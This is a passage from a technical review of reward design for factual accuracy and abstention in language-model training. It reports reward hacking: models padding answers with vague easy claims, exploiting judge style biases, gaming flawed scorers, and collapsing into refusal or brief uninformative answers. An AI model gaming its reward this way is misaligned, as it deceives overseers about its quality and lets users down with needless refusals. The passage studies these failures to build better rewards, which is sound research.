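Adding a reward for detail to the precision reward raised the model's precision from 69.7% to 74.5%, but the share of comparisons it won against the original model's answers fell to 36.9%. The gain in precision was unexpected, because a longer answer has to draw on less familiar facts. The model achieved it by filling its answers with general statements that were easy to get right. Only the comparisons showed that the answers had got worse, since both factual measures improved.

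The relevance term fixed this only when its weight was large enough relative to that of the detail term. With $\lambda = 0.1$, going from 29 supported claims to 44 adds about 0.04 to the reward, as much as raising the chance of winning the comparison by 40 percentage points. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the same 15 claims add only as much as raising that chance by about four points.

### Vague statements and favored styles

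Vagueness is harder to detect than irrelevance, because a vague answer addresses the question and contains no errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues found it in models trained on VeriScore's percentage of supported claims. To learn why their all-or-nothing check did better, they tried three rewards that each kept some of its features:

- VeriScore turned into a pass or fail at 0.5. This remained sensitive to the style of the answer, and general quality suffered.
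- The percentage of claims that the evidence does not contradict. The model responded with correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.
- A factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same language model that ran the all-or-nothing check. The model exploited that checker's preference for certain styles.

The successful reward combined a binary score, a search for contradictions, and a judgment of the whole answer, none of which was enough alone.

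A general quality judge does not solve these problems, because it has its own bias. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on its ten-point scale. Its ratings depended far more on how thoroughly an answer covered the topic.

### An ambiguous case in CT reports

A falling score on another metric doesn't always prove hacking. In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on three-dimensional CT scans of the chest and abdomen, and tested five rewards on 1,564 chest scans. BLEU-1 measures shared words, RadBERT extracts disease labels, and RaTE compares medical entities by meaning. FORTE matches keywords for the severity, location, appearance and diagnosis of each abnormality.

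| Reward | BLEU-1 | RadBERT F1 | RaTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.406 | 0.510 | 0.389 |
| Word overlap | 0.499 | 0.531 | 0.407 |
| RadBERT | 0.456 | 0.547 | 0.387 |
| RaTE | 0.331 | 0.538 | 0.433 |
| Original FORTE | 0.404 | 0.499 | 0.405 |
| Revised FORTE | 0.492 | 0.548 | 0.412 |

Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect reward hacking under RaTE because the word-overlap scores fell sharply. But RadBERT F1, which was not part of that reward, rose from 0.510 to 0.538. Recall rose from 0.464 to 0.545 and precision fell from 0.566 to 0.530, which would be consistent with longer reports that name more diseases. Whether that is better or worse depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed disease. BLEU cannot show whether the reports improved, because it also falls when a correct report uses different words.

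The original FORTE reward is a more convincing example of a flawed scorer. Training on it raised the FORTE score from 0.402 to 0.433, while RadBERT F1 fell slightly. One fault was that it paired sentences across the two reports before comparing keywords, so a cyst in the liver could match a cyst in the kidney.

The revised version compares findings only within the same organ or region and uses a broader list of keywords and synonyms, which two clinicians helped compile. It also gives a reward of zero to any report that repeats itself. This rule would have caught the phrase "aspiration or aspiration", which Zhang and colleagues' factual reward missed. Repairing the scorer removes a flaw rather than just slowing its exploitation, but only if someone has noticed the flaw.

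### Staying close to the starting model

Other safeguards leave the scorer unchanged and limit how far training can shift the model. The oldest is to keep some likelihood training on human-written texts. This maintains grammar and a normal length, since a model that stops early gives low probability to the rest of the human text. But it doesn't reliably preserve content. Delbrouck and colleagues' best model was trained with a likelihood term and still almost never expressed uncertainty. The method also requires good reference texts, which open-ended questions usually lack.

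The KL penalty requires no reference texts. It charges the model $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_0(y \mid x)\big)$ over the model's own texts. Korbak and colleagues' formula for the optimum gives the relative probability of any two texts:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1 \mid x)}{p^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p_0(y_1 \mid x)}{p_0(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

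If a hacked text scores 0.1 higher than an honest one, the optimal policy multiplies the hacked text's probability relative to the honest one's by 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 148 at $\beta = 0.02$.

Suppose half of the starting model's reports are accurate, with a true quality of 0.9, and the scorer grades them correctly. The other half have a true quality of 0.3. The scorer grades most of these correctly too, but it gives 1.0 to some because of their wording, and these make up 1% of all reports. The table shows the best possible model for several values of $\beta$.

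| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Average score | Average true quality | Reports that fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 3.1 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Over 99% |

The score rises all the way down the table, but quality peaks and then falls below where it started, a decline that the score alone would not reveal. At first, training mostly replaces low-scoring reports with accurate ones. When few low-scoring reports are left, the only way to raise the score further is to replace accurate reports with inaccurate ones that the scorer rates higher.

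The example also shows which hacks a KL penalty can prevent. Switching entirely to a kind of text that the starting model writes 1% of the time produces a KL divergence of only $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. The divergence is far larger for strange text. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for token sequences that a learned reward model scored as highly as possible. It calculated that using the best one for 1% of a chatbot's answers would raise the average reward by only 0.026. The KL divergence would be 13.35, because the chatbot would almost never have written that sequence. A KL penalty is therefore a good defense against gibberish but a weak one against short, vague or off-topic answers, which the starting model already writes fairly often.

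The right value of $\beta$ is hard to predict. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested their binary reward with $\beta$ at 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers that seldom contained errors. At 0.003, the answers stayed informative. Yet their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001, and the model kept its AlpacaEval score. The test was presumably on the 4B model, whose main run used 0.003, so a value that is safe for one model may fail for another.

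### Over-optimization

This rise and fall of true quality is called over-optimization, and researchers first measured it with learned models of human preference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model that supplied the training labels. Researchers trained other reward models on those labels, then optimized a text generator to maximize their scores. Too much optimization eventually lowered the gold model's score, both with reinforcement learning and when the generator sampled many texts and kept the one the learned reward model scored highest.

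With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the learned reward model and on its training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. According to this formula, a model has lost its entire gain when its KL divergence reaches 7.4 times the value at the peak.

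Over-optimization also occurs in methods that drop the reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A simple quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact shape of the curve. Correcting for length did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

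Kwa and colleagues asked when a KL penalty can prevent reward hacking. They write the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, the penalty can fail completely. A model can then earn an enormous average reward by occasionally writing a text with an extreme error, while the KL divergence stays close to zero and the texts are no better than before. If both quality and error are light-tailed, the two are independent, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty keeps improving quality.

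Most factuality rewards cannot produce the first case, because precision, F1 and binary checks all lie between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. But a bounded reward can still be wrong, and the second case also requires the reward's errors to be independent of quality. In factuality scoring, the errors usually depend on quality, since a vague report is less useful and the scorer is less likely to detect its faults.

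Kwa and colleagues show that even a scorer that is correct on average at every level of quality can mislead. In their example, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer is noisy for texts with quality between −1 and 1 but exact for all others. Selecting for ever higher scores then favors mediocre texts with large upward errors over excellent ones with accurate scores. The average quality of the selected texts therefore approaches a limit instead of growing indefinitely. That limit is 1, not 0 as they state, because the better mediocre texts need smaller errors to reach the same score.

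The amount of data behind a learned reward also limits how hard it is worth optimizing, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ comparisons between answers are available, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, then no training method with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can improve the average reward by more than

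$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The best of $k$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$ above the mean, and always choosing one particular answer out of $k$ equally likely ones gives a KL divergence of $\log k$. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, so they can't support a choice better than the best of $2M$.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence. If data are the limiting factor, increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by about 11%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, Aouad and colleagues found that this law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

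All this evidence concerns rewards learned from preferences. A checker that searches the web doesn't learn from a fixed set of comparisons, so $M$ has no direct counterpart and the law can't be used to set a KL budget. The basic warning still applies, because it requires only that some bad texts outscore good ones.

### Safeguards in the reward and in testing

Composite rewards work best when the scorers have different flaws. BERTScore penalizes missing text that RadGraph allows, and a relevance judge penalizes padding that a precision score allows. Combining scorers helps much less when they share a flaw. For example, all the components of RadCliQ compare a report with the same reference, so none of them would penalize the model for leaving out a finding that the radiologist had also omitted. The weights also matter, since irrelevant facts returned at $\lambda = 0.1$.

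Matching training answers by length does not stop a model from replacing specific facts with general ones. Two studies, one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues and the other by Chen, Asai and colleagues, built their DPO pairs from answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so without this limit the model could learn to be brief instead of accurate. In the first study, the DPO model still lost most comparisons with the original model.

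Early stopping ends training before the damage grows. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped a run if any of ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10%. Such a rule can detect only the damage that its benchmarks measure. Under the VeriScore reward, Qwen3-8B went from 92.8 to 92.2 on grade-school mathematics and from 83.5 to 83.4 on a coding test, but its AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so a team that monitored only mathematics and code would have missed the decline. If the rule applied to that run, it took effect late, since the drop was already well over 10%. Benchmarks used to decide when to stop training also no longer provide fully independent evidence about the finished model.

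Using different scorers for training and testing can reveal reward hacking, though it doesn't prevent it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues changed both the fact-checker and the relevance judge. The original Llama model with eight billion parameters compared the answers during training, and GPT-4o compared them in the final tests. A model that had only learned to exploit the Llama judge's biases would probably have done worse with GPT-4o, unless both judges share those biases. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call the change of fact-checker only partial evidence against overfitting.

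### Do binary rewards resist hacking?

Chen, Asai and colleagues claim that a binary reward inherently resists hacking, and the formula for the optimum partly supports this claim. All passing texts earn the same reward, so the optimum keeps them in the same proportions as in the starting model. A graded reward still favors the higher-scoring of two good texts, even when their scores are close. With $\beta = 0.001$, the optimum raises the probability of an answer scoring 0.98 relative to one scoring 0.95 by a factor of about $10^{13}$, even if the scores differ only because of incidental wording.

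However, the protection is weaker before an answer passes. If a style turns a fail into a pass for one answer in 50, it raises the expected reward by 0.02. A graded scorer that always gave that style a 0.02 bonus would produce the same average gradient.

The reward also favors short answers, even when the checker makes no errors. Suppose the starting model writes five claims half the time and 30 claims the other half, and each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing. All the claims pass in 59% of the short answers and 4% of the long ones. With $\beta$ at 0.001 or 0.003, the optimum gives almost all its probability to passing answers, and 93% of these are short. The collapse into brief answers at 0.001 therefore moved the model towards what the reward favors. The stronger penalty barely changes the optimum in this example, so it probably helped by slowing the model's drift during a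 limited run.

The experiments support the same conclusion. When Chen, Asai and colleagues converted VeriScore into a binary reward, the problems with style remained, so the binary form cannot explain why their own reward was robust. The less complete answers in Wang, Yang and colleagues' study and the near tie in Luo, Peng and colleagues' comparison are further reasons for doubt.

A binary reward is a reasonable way to stop a model from optimizing for meaningless differences between good answers. It still needs a separate measure of relevance and completeness, because an answer that makes no factual claims cannot contradict the evidence and so earns the full reward.

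## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

Many reinforcement learning runs give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p$ for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing gives a higher expected reward even when $p$ is 0.01.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who use these scores to choose between models therefore favor models that guess.

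The policy gradient has the same effect. Suppose a group of four answers contains one correct answer, one wrong answer and two abstentions. The mean reward is 0.25, so the abstentions get an advantage of −0.25, the same as the wrong answer. If no answer in the group is correct, every advantage is zero. Training therefore discourages abstention on questions the model can sometimes answer, and doesn't encourage it on questions the model can't answer. The model uses the same parameters for both kinds of question, so the habit of answering probably spreads from the first kind to the second.

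### Evidence that models learn to guess

DeepSeek-R1's low factual precision, 44.7% compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, is consistent with this account. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found a similar gap between two smaller models, the reasoning model QwQ-32B (38.3%) and Qwen2.5-32B (51.4%). QwQ also made more supported claims per answer, 27.3 compared with 21.9, so it may have lost precision partly by attempting more, whereas R1 made fewer supported claims than V3. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy. But the models in each pair differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

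Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran a cleaner test by comparing the same models before and after training. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After ordinary training on answerable problems, none of the four models refused more than 2% of the unanswerable ones, and some refusal rates had fallen by more than 80%.

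The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and give the model a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable mathematics | 2% | 90% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy, grade-school mathematics | 90% | 85% |
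| Accuracy, 2023 AMC competition | 57% | 50% |

The 99% comes from a test that contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The tests of accuracy on answerable questions were all mathematical, so they don't show how often the model would needlessly refuse factual questions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned much less. It refused 35% of the unanswerable factual questions, but only 1% and 4% of the problems in two tests of unanswerable mathematics.

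The model still gets no reward for refusing an answerable question, however hard it is. The reward encourages it to admit ignorance only if it can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. If a problem has a 10% chance of being unanswerable, refusing gives an average reward of 0.1 and answering gives $0.9p$, where $p$ is the model's chance of being correct if the problem is answerable. Refusing is then better only if $p$ is below about 11%.

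### Setting the threshold

A more direct approach is to give abstention its own reward. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention $a$ and a wrong answer $-c$. Answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which exceeds $a$ if

$$p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}$$

When abstention earns 0, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$. The table gives some examples.

| Reward for abstaining | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
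|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 75% |
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each test question, so that one model can adapt to different stakes. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Language models don't yet follow such instructions well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. It also cites a reinforcement learning experiment in which the stated threshold hardly affected the trained model's decisions. The usual alternative is to fix the penalty during training, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty then gives only one balance between accuracy and coverage.

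The model's chance of being right also changes during training, so a penalty that suits the starting model may later be too lenient. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small Qwen model began with 70% accuracy on the grade-school mathematics problems it answered. One run used a penalty with a threshold of 75%, which should have favored abstention, but accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps and the model kept answering. With a threshold of 90%, accuracy reached only 77% and 80% in two runs, so answering never became worthwhile.

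### The three-way reward in practice

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other benchmarks. The table gives average percentages for Llama-3.1-8B when it could read retrieved documents. R-Tuning is supervised training in which the target answer is "I don't know" for any question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. The binary reward here was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

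| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Supervised | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers and eliminated abstention. The three-way reward lowered the share of correct answers by 7.8 points relative to the binary reward, and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. The extra abstentions therefore replaced answers that would have been right only about a fifth of the time, well below the 50% threshold.

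The drop in correct answers is easier to see when the model has no documents to use. Training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but it also reduced correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. On MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts, correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The thresholds below come from the formula, and the other columns are percentages on CRAG.

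| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they measure truthfulness as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the reward with abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth half a correct answer, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right value depends on how bad an abstention is for the user.

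Some researchers vary the reward for abstaining with the question. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes the three-way reward for its fixed threshold of 50% and sets the reward for abstaining to $1-2p$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, estimated from the sampled answers. But the average reward for answering is $2p-1$, so abstaining is still better only if $p$ is below one half. The change doubles the gap between the two expected rewards but leaves the threshold at 50%. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, also bases the reward for abstaining on the estimated chance of success. It then lowers that reward if the model abstains too often across the batch.

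### When abstention takes over

A bad checker can make a three-way reward fail completely. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with simple matching rules, the trained model answered only 3.6% of questions, all incorrectly. Matching rules can reject a correct answer because of its wording. If they accept a share $t$ of correct answers, and the model's answer is correct with probability $p$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if $pt$ exceeds one half. When $t$ is below one half, abstaining has the higher expected reward even if the model is certain of its answer.

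A model in this state has trouble recovering. If it abstains with probability 0.999, about 99% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so every advantage in those groups is zero. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the KL penalty can also fail to correct this. In a model whose only choice is whether to abstain, the penalty's gradient with respect to the logit includes the factor $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the probability of abstaining. At 0.999 this factor is only about 0.001, so the penalty hardly pulls the model back.

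### Paying abstention as much as a correct answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues use an all-or-nothing check that gives a reward of 1 to any answer without a contradiction, and "I don't know" never contains one. A model therefore does best by abstaining unless it is 100% certain of its answer, and it can earn the maximum reward by always abstaining.

The KL penalty discourages the model from replacing correct answers with abstentions, which earn the same reward. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, abstains 8% of the time and is otherwise wrong. Under a weak penalty, the optimal model almost never answers wrongly and keeps the other two outcomes in their original ratio, so it answers correctly about 71% of the time and abstains about 29% of the time. On an unfamiliar question, however, the model may be unable to tell which of its possible answers is right,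 and only abstaining is certain to avoid a wrong answer.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model had to answer. All figures are percentages, and some can be calculated from the others.

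| Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct if forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 20.6 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 48.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 48.8 |

Of the PopQA questions that the model attempted, it got 40.2% right after training, up from 22.3%. On GPQA the share was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. When forced to answer, the model was about as accurate as before, which shows that it had become better at choosing when to answer. On PopQA, abstaining removed 2.4 percentage points of correct answers and 44.4 points of wrong ones.

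The reward alone can't explain why the model still answered some questions, since it favored abstaining on every one. The KL penalty and the limited length of training presumably kept the model from going that far. Even so, most of the answers it gave on PopQA were wrong.

### Rewarding a stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right, leaving users to choose their own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is best on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, and $q$ as the stated confidence, their reward is

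$$r = z - (q - z)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The first term rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right, and the second is zero only if the model states $q = p$. With $p = 0.7$, the model earns 0.49 if it honestly states $q = 0.7$ and 0.40 if it claims certainty by stating $q = 1$.

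Some proper scoring rules fail here, including the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors without limit. Adding it to the correctness reward gives an honest model an average reward of $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, which is more than the model would average on an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success.

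Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so the model would often lack evidence. The table also shows averages for six tests not used in training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

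| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the correctness reward had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims certainty. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Adding the Brier score to the reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. On the other tests the error was 0.21, which is a clear improvement but still too large for a user to trust a stated confidence of 90%.

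### Partial ignorance in long answers

A model may know only some of the facts in a biography, so a choice between answering and refusing is too coarse. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on short and long answers together. For short questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being correct was above 10%. A long answer received 1 only if the evidence supported every claim, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. They used no KL penalty.

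On FActScore biographies, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers without an error rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. But this measure counts an answer with no claims as error-free, and human evaluators found that the model refused about 30% of the requests. Refusals may therefore account for most of the gain. The average number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 8.0, and the share of claims that were correct rose from 28.7% to 75.7%.

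Answers also shrank from 8.5 claims to 4.2 when the model had a document to work from. Wang and colleagues tried penalizing answers with fewer claims than the original model's. This made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

The refusals also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model stopped refusing such questions entirely. A developer who tests with the instruction but deploys without it could badly overestimate how often the model will refuse unanswerable questions.

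The calibration-aware generation method of Luo and colleagues (May 2026) lets a model drop the doubtful parts of an answer and keep the rest. It uses supervised training on reasoning steps labeled reliable or unreliable. The table compares the method's average VeriScore F1 with the scores from training models to abstain and from training with the better of two online factuality rewards.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
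|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| Abstention | 37.9 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Online factuality reward | 59.9 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-aware | 63.2 | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| Calibration-aware, then distillation | 66.1 | 70.6 | – |

In the last row, a stronger model also corrected the trained model's own outputs word by word. The abstention scores are so low partly because VeriScore gives zero to any answer with no supported claims, whether it is a refusal or entirely false. A measure that penalized false claims more heavily would narrow the gap. When the model can partly fulfill a request, though, leaving out doubtful statements is clearly better than refusing altogether.

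### The cost of a missed answer

In medicine, the consequences of leaving out a finding depend on the finding. If a radiology report doesn't mention a pneumothorax, readers will usually assume that there isn't one. To abstain, a model therefore has to write that the finding is uncertain rather than omit it.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, a model never gains by abstaining on a yes-or-no finding. One of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected reward of at least 0. If a pneumothorax has a 30% chance of being present, for example, "no pneumothorax" has a 70% chance of being right and an expected reward of 0.4.

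Rewards based on how harmful each mistake is would favor different answers. Suppose the reward subtracts 50 points for missing a pneumothorax, 5 for a false alarm, and 1 for asking a radiologist to look again. If $p$ is the chance that the finding is present, ruling it out loses $50p$ points on average and reporting it loses $5(1-p)$. The model should rule it out only if $p$ is below 2%, report it as definite only if $p$ is above 80%, and ask for another look in between, such as at 30%.

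These penalties are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real-world harm ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A single penalty for all 14 findings on a radiology checklist would be simpler, but a missed pneumothorax would then count the same as a missed healed fracture.

Too much caution is also a problem, because every flagged case takes a radiologist's time. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a study of general questions, found that without a penalty for refusing answerable questions, accuracy on them fell sharply and needless refusals rose. A penalty of 1 worked better than a penalty of 0.5 on both measures. Applying such a penalty requires knowing which questions are answerable, which is difficult when an X-ray is ambiguous.

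If a model states its confidence, these penalties don't have to be fixed during training. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence to a whole report or to each sentence, so a hospital could choose which sentences to send for review. The reward is the logarithmic score, and the updates apply only to the words that state the confidence. The model therefore has no direct incentive to write an obviously wrong report and score well by giving it low confidence, which would be a risk if the reward could also change the report.

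## What the training can guarantee about reliability

A hospital considering a report generator will want to know how often the generator's reports contain a serious error, but it cannot get that rate from convergence theory. The theory describes where training ends up in terms of the average reward on the training inputs, which may differ greatly from the accuracy of one report on a new patient.

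### What convergence means

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected reward averaged over all the training inputs. Each update adds $\eta \hat g$ to the parameters, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\hat g$ is an unbiased estimate of the gradient with variance at most $\sigma^2$. Suppose $J$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, then over $K$ updates

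$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\eta K} + L\eta\sigma^2$$

Smoothness implies that an update raises the expected reward by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla J\|^2 - \frac{L\eta^2\sigma^2}{2}$ on average. The total rise cannot exceed 1, so summing over the $K$ updates gives the bound. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, both terms of the bound shrink as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so 100 times as many updates make it 10 times smaller. A good baseline lowers $\sigma^2$, which speeds up training without changing the objective.

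The gradient therefore becomes small, so the model approaches a stationary point, where tiny changes to the parameters hardly affect the expected reward. The expected reward at such a point can still be low. The report writer that should mention a finding has a gradient of 0.032 when it does so 20% of the time. If unlucky samples lower that rate to 0.1%, the gradient falls to 0.0002. By this measure training has almost converged, yet the expected reward is 0.7002, when the worst possible value is 0.7 and the best is 0.9.

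The bound also requires unbiased gradient estimates. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, clipping, and most methods that weight words differently all introduce bias. These methods may work better in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

### From an average to a single answer

Even a perfect scorer and a high average leave room for many flawed answers. If each claim is independently correct with the same probability, the chance that a whole answer is correct falls quickly with its length:

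| Factual precision | 5 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 96% |

Precision would have to be about 99.7% for 95% of 20-claim answers to be free of errors. The best model that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained averaged 68.1% precision.

Real errors are not independent, and precision alone gives little information about how they are spread across answers. Suppose every answer has 20 claims and average precision is 95%. If each answer contains exactly one error, no answer is fully correct, but if all the errors fall in one answer out of every 20, 95% of answers are fully correct. A developer who cares about whole answers has to directly measure the share that are error-free.

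The size of the test limits what such a measurement can establish. If a model makes serious errors at rate $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

| Cases without a serious error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

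The radiologist comparison by Zhang and colleagues used 50 cases, so even finding no serious errors would have been compatible with a serious error in every 17 or 18 reports. If 300 cases contain no serious errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.0%. A single error raises it to about 1.6%.

### New inputs and rare findings

These limits apply only to inputs like the ones in the test. The 68.1% precision that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report is an average over six benchmarks, and the same trained model ranged from 47.1% on biographies to 79.7% on a set of general factual requests. Someone who asks mostly about people would find more than half of the model's claims unsupported. The inputs to a radiology model change in a similar way when it moves from outpatients to an emergency department, and its old average could be too high or too low there.

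Rare findings require much larger tests. If 1% of patients have a disease, a test on 1,000 patients includes about 10 who have it. A model that detects all 10 could still miss as many as 26% of future cases. Testing it on 300 patients with the disease would require about 30,000 examinations, unless the developers collect extra positive cases.

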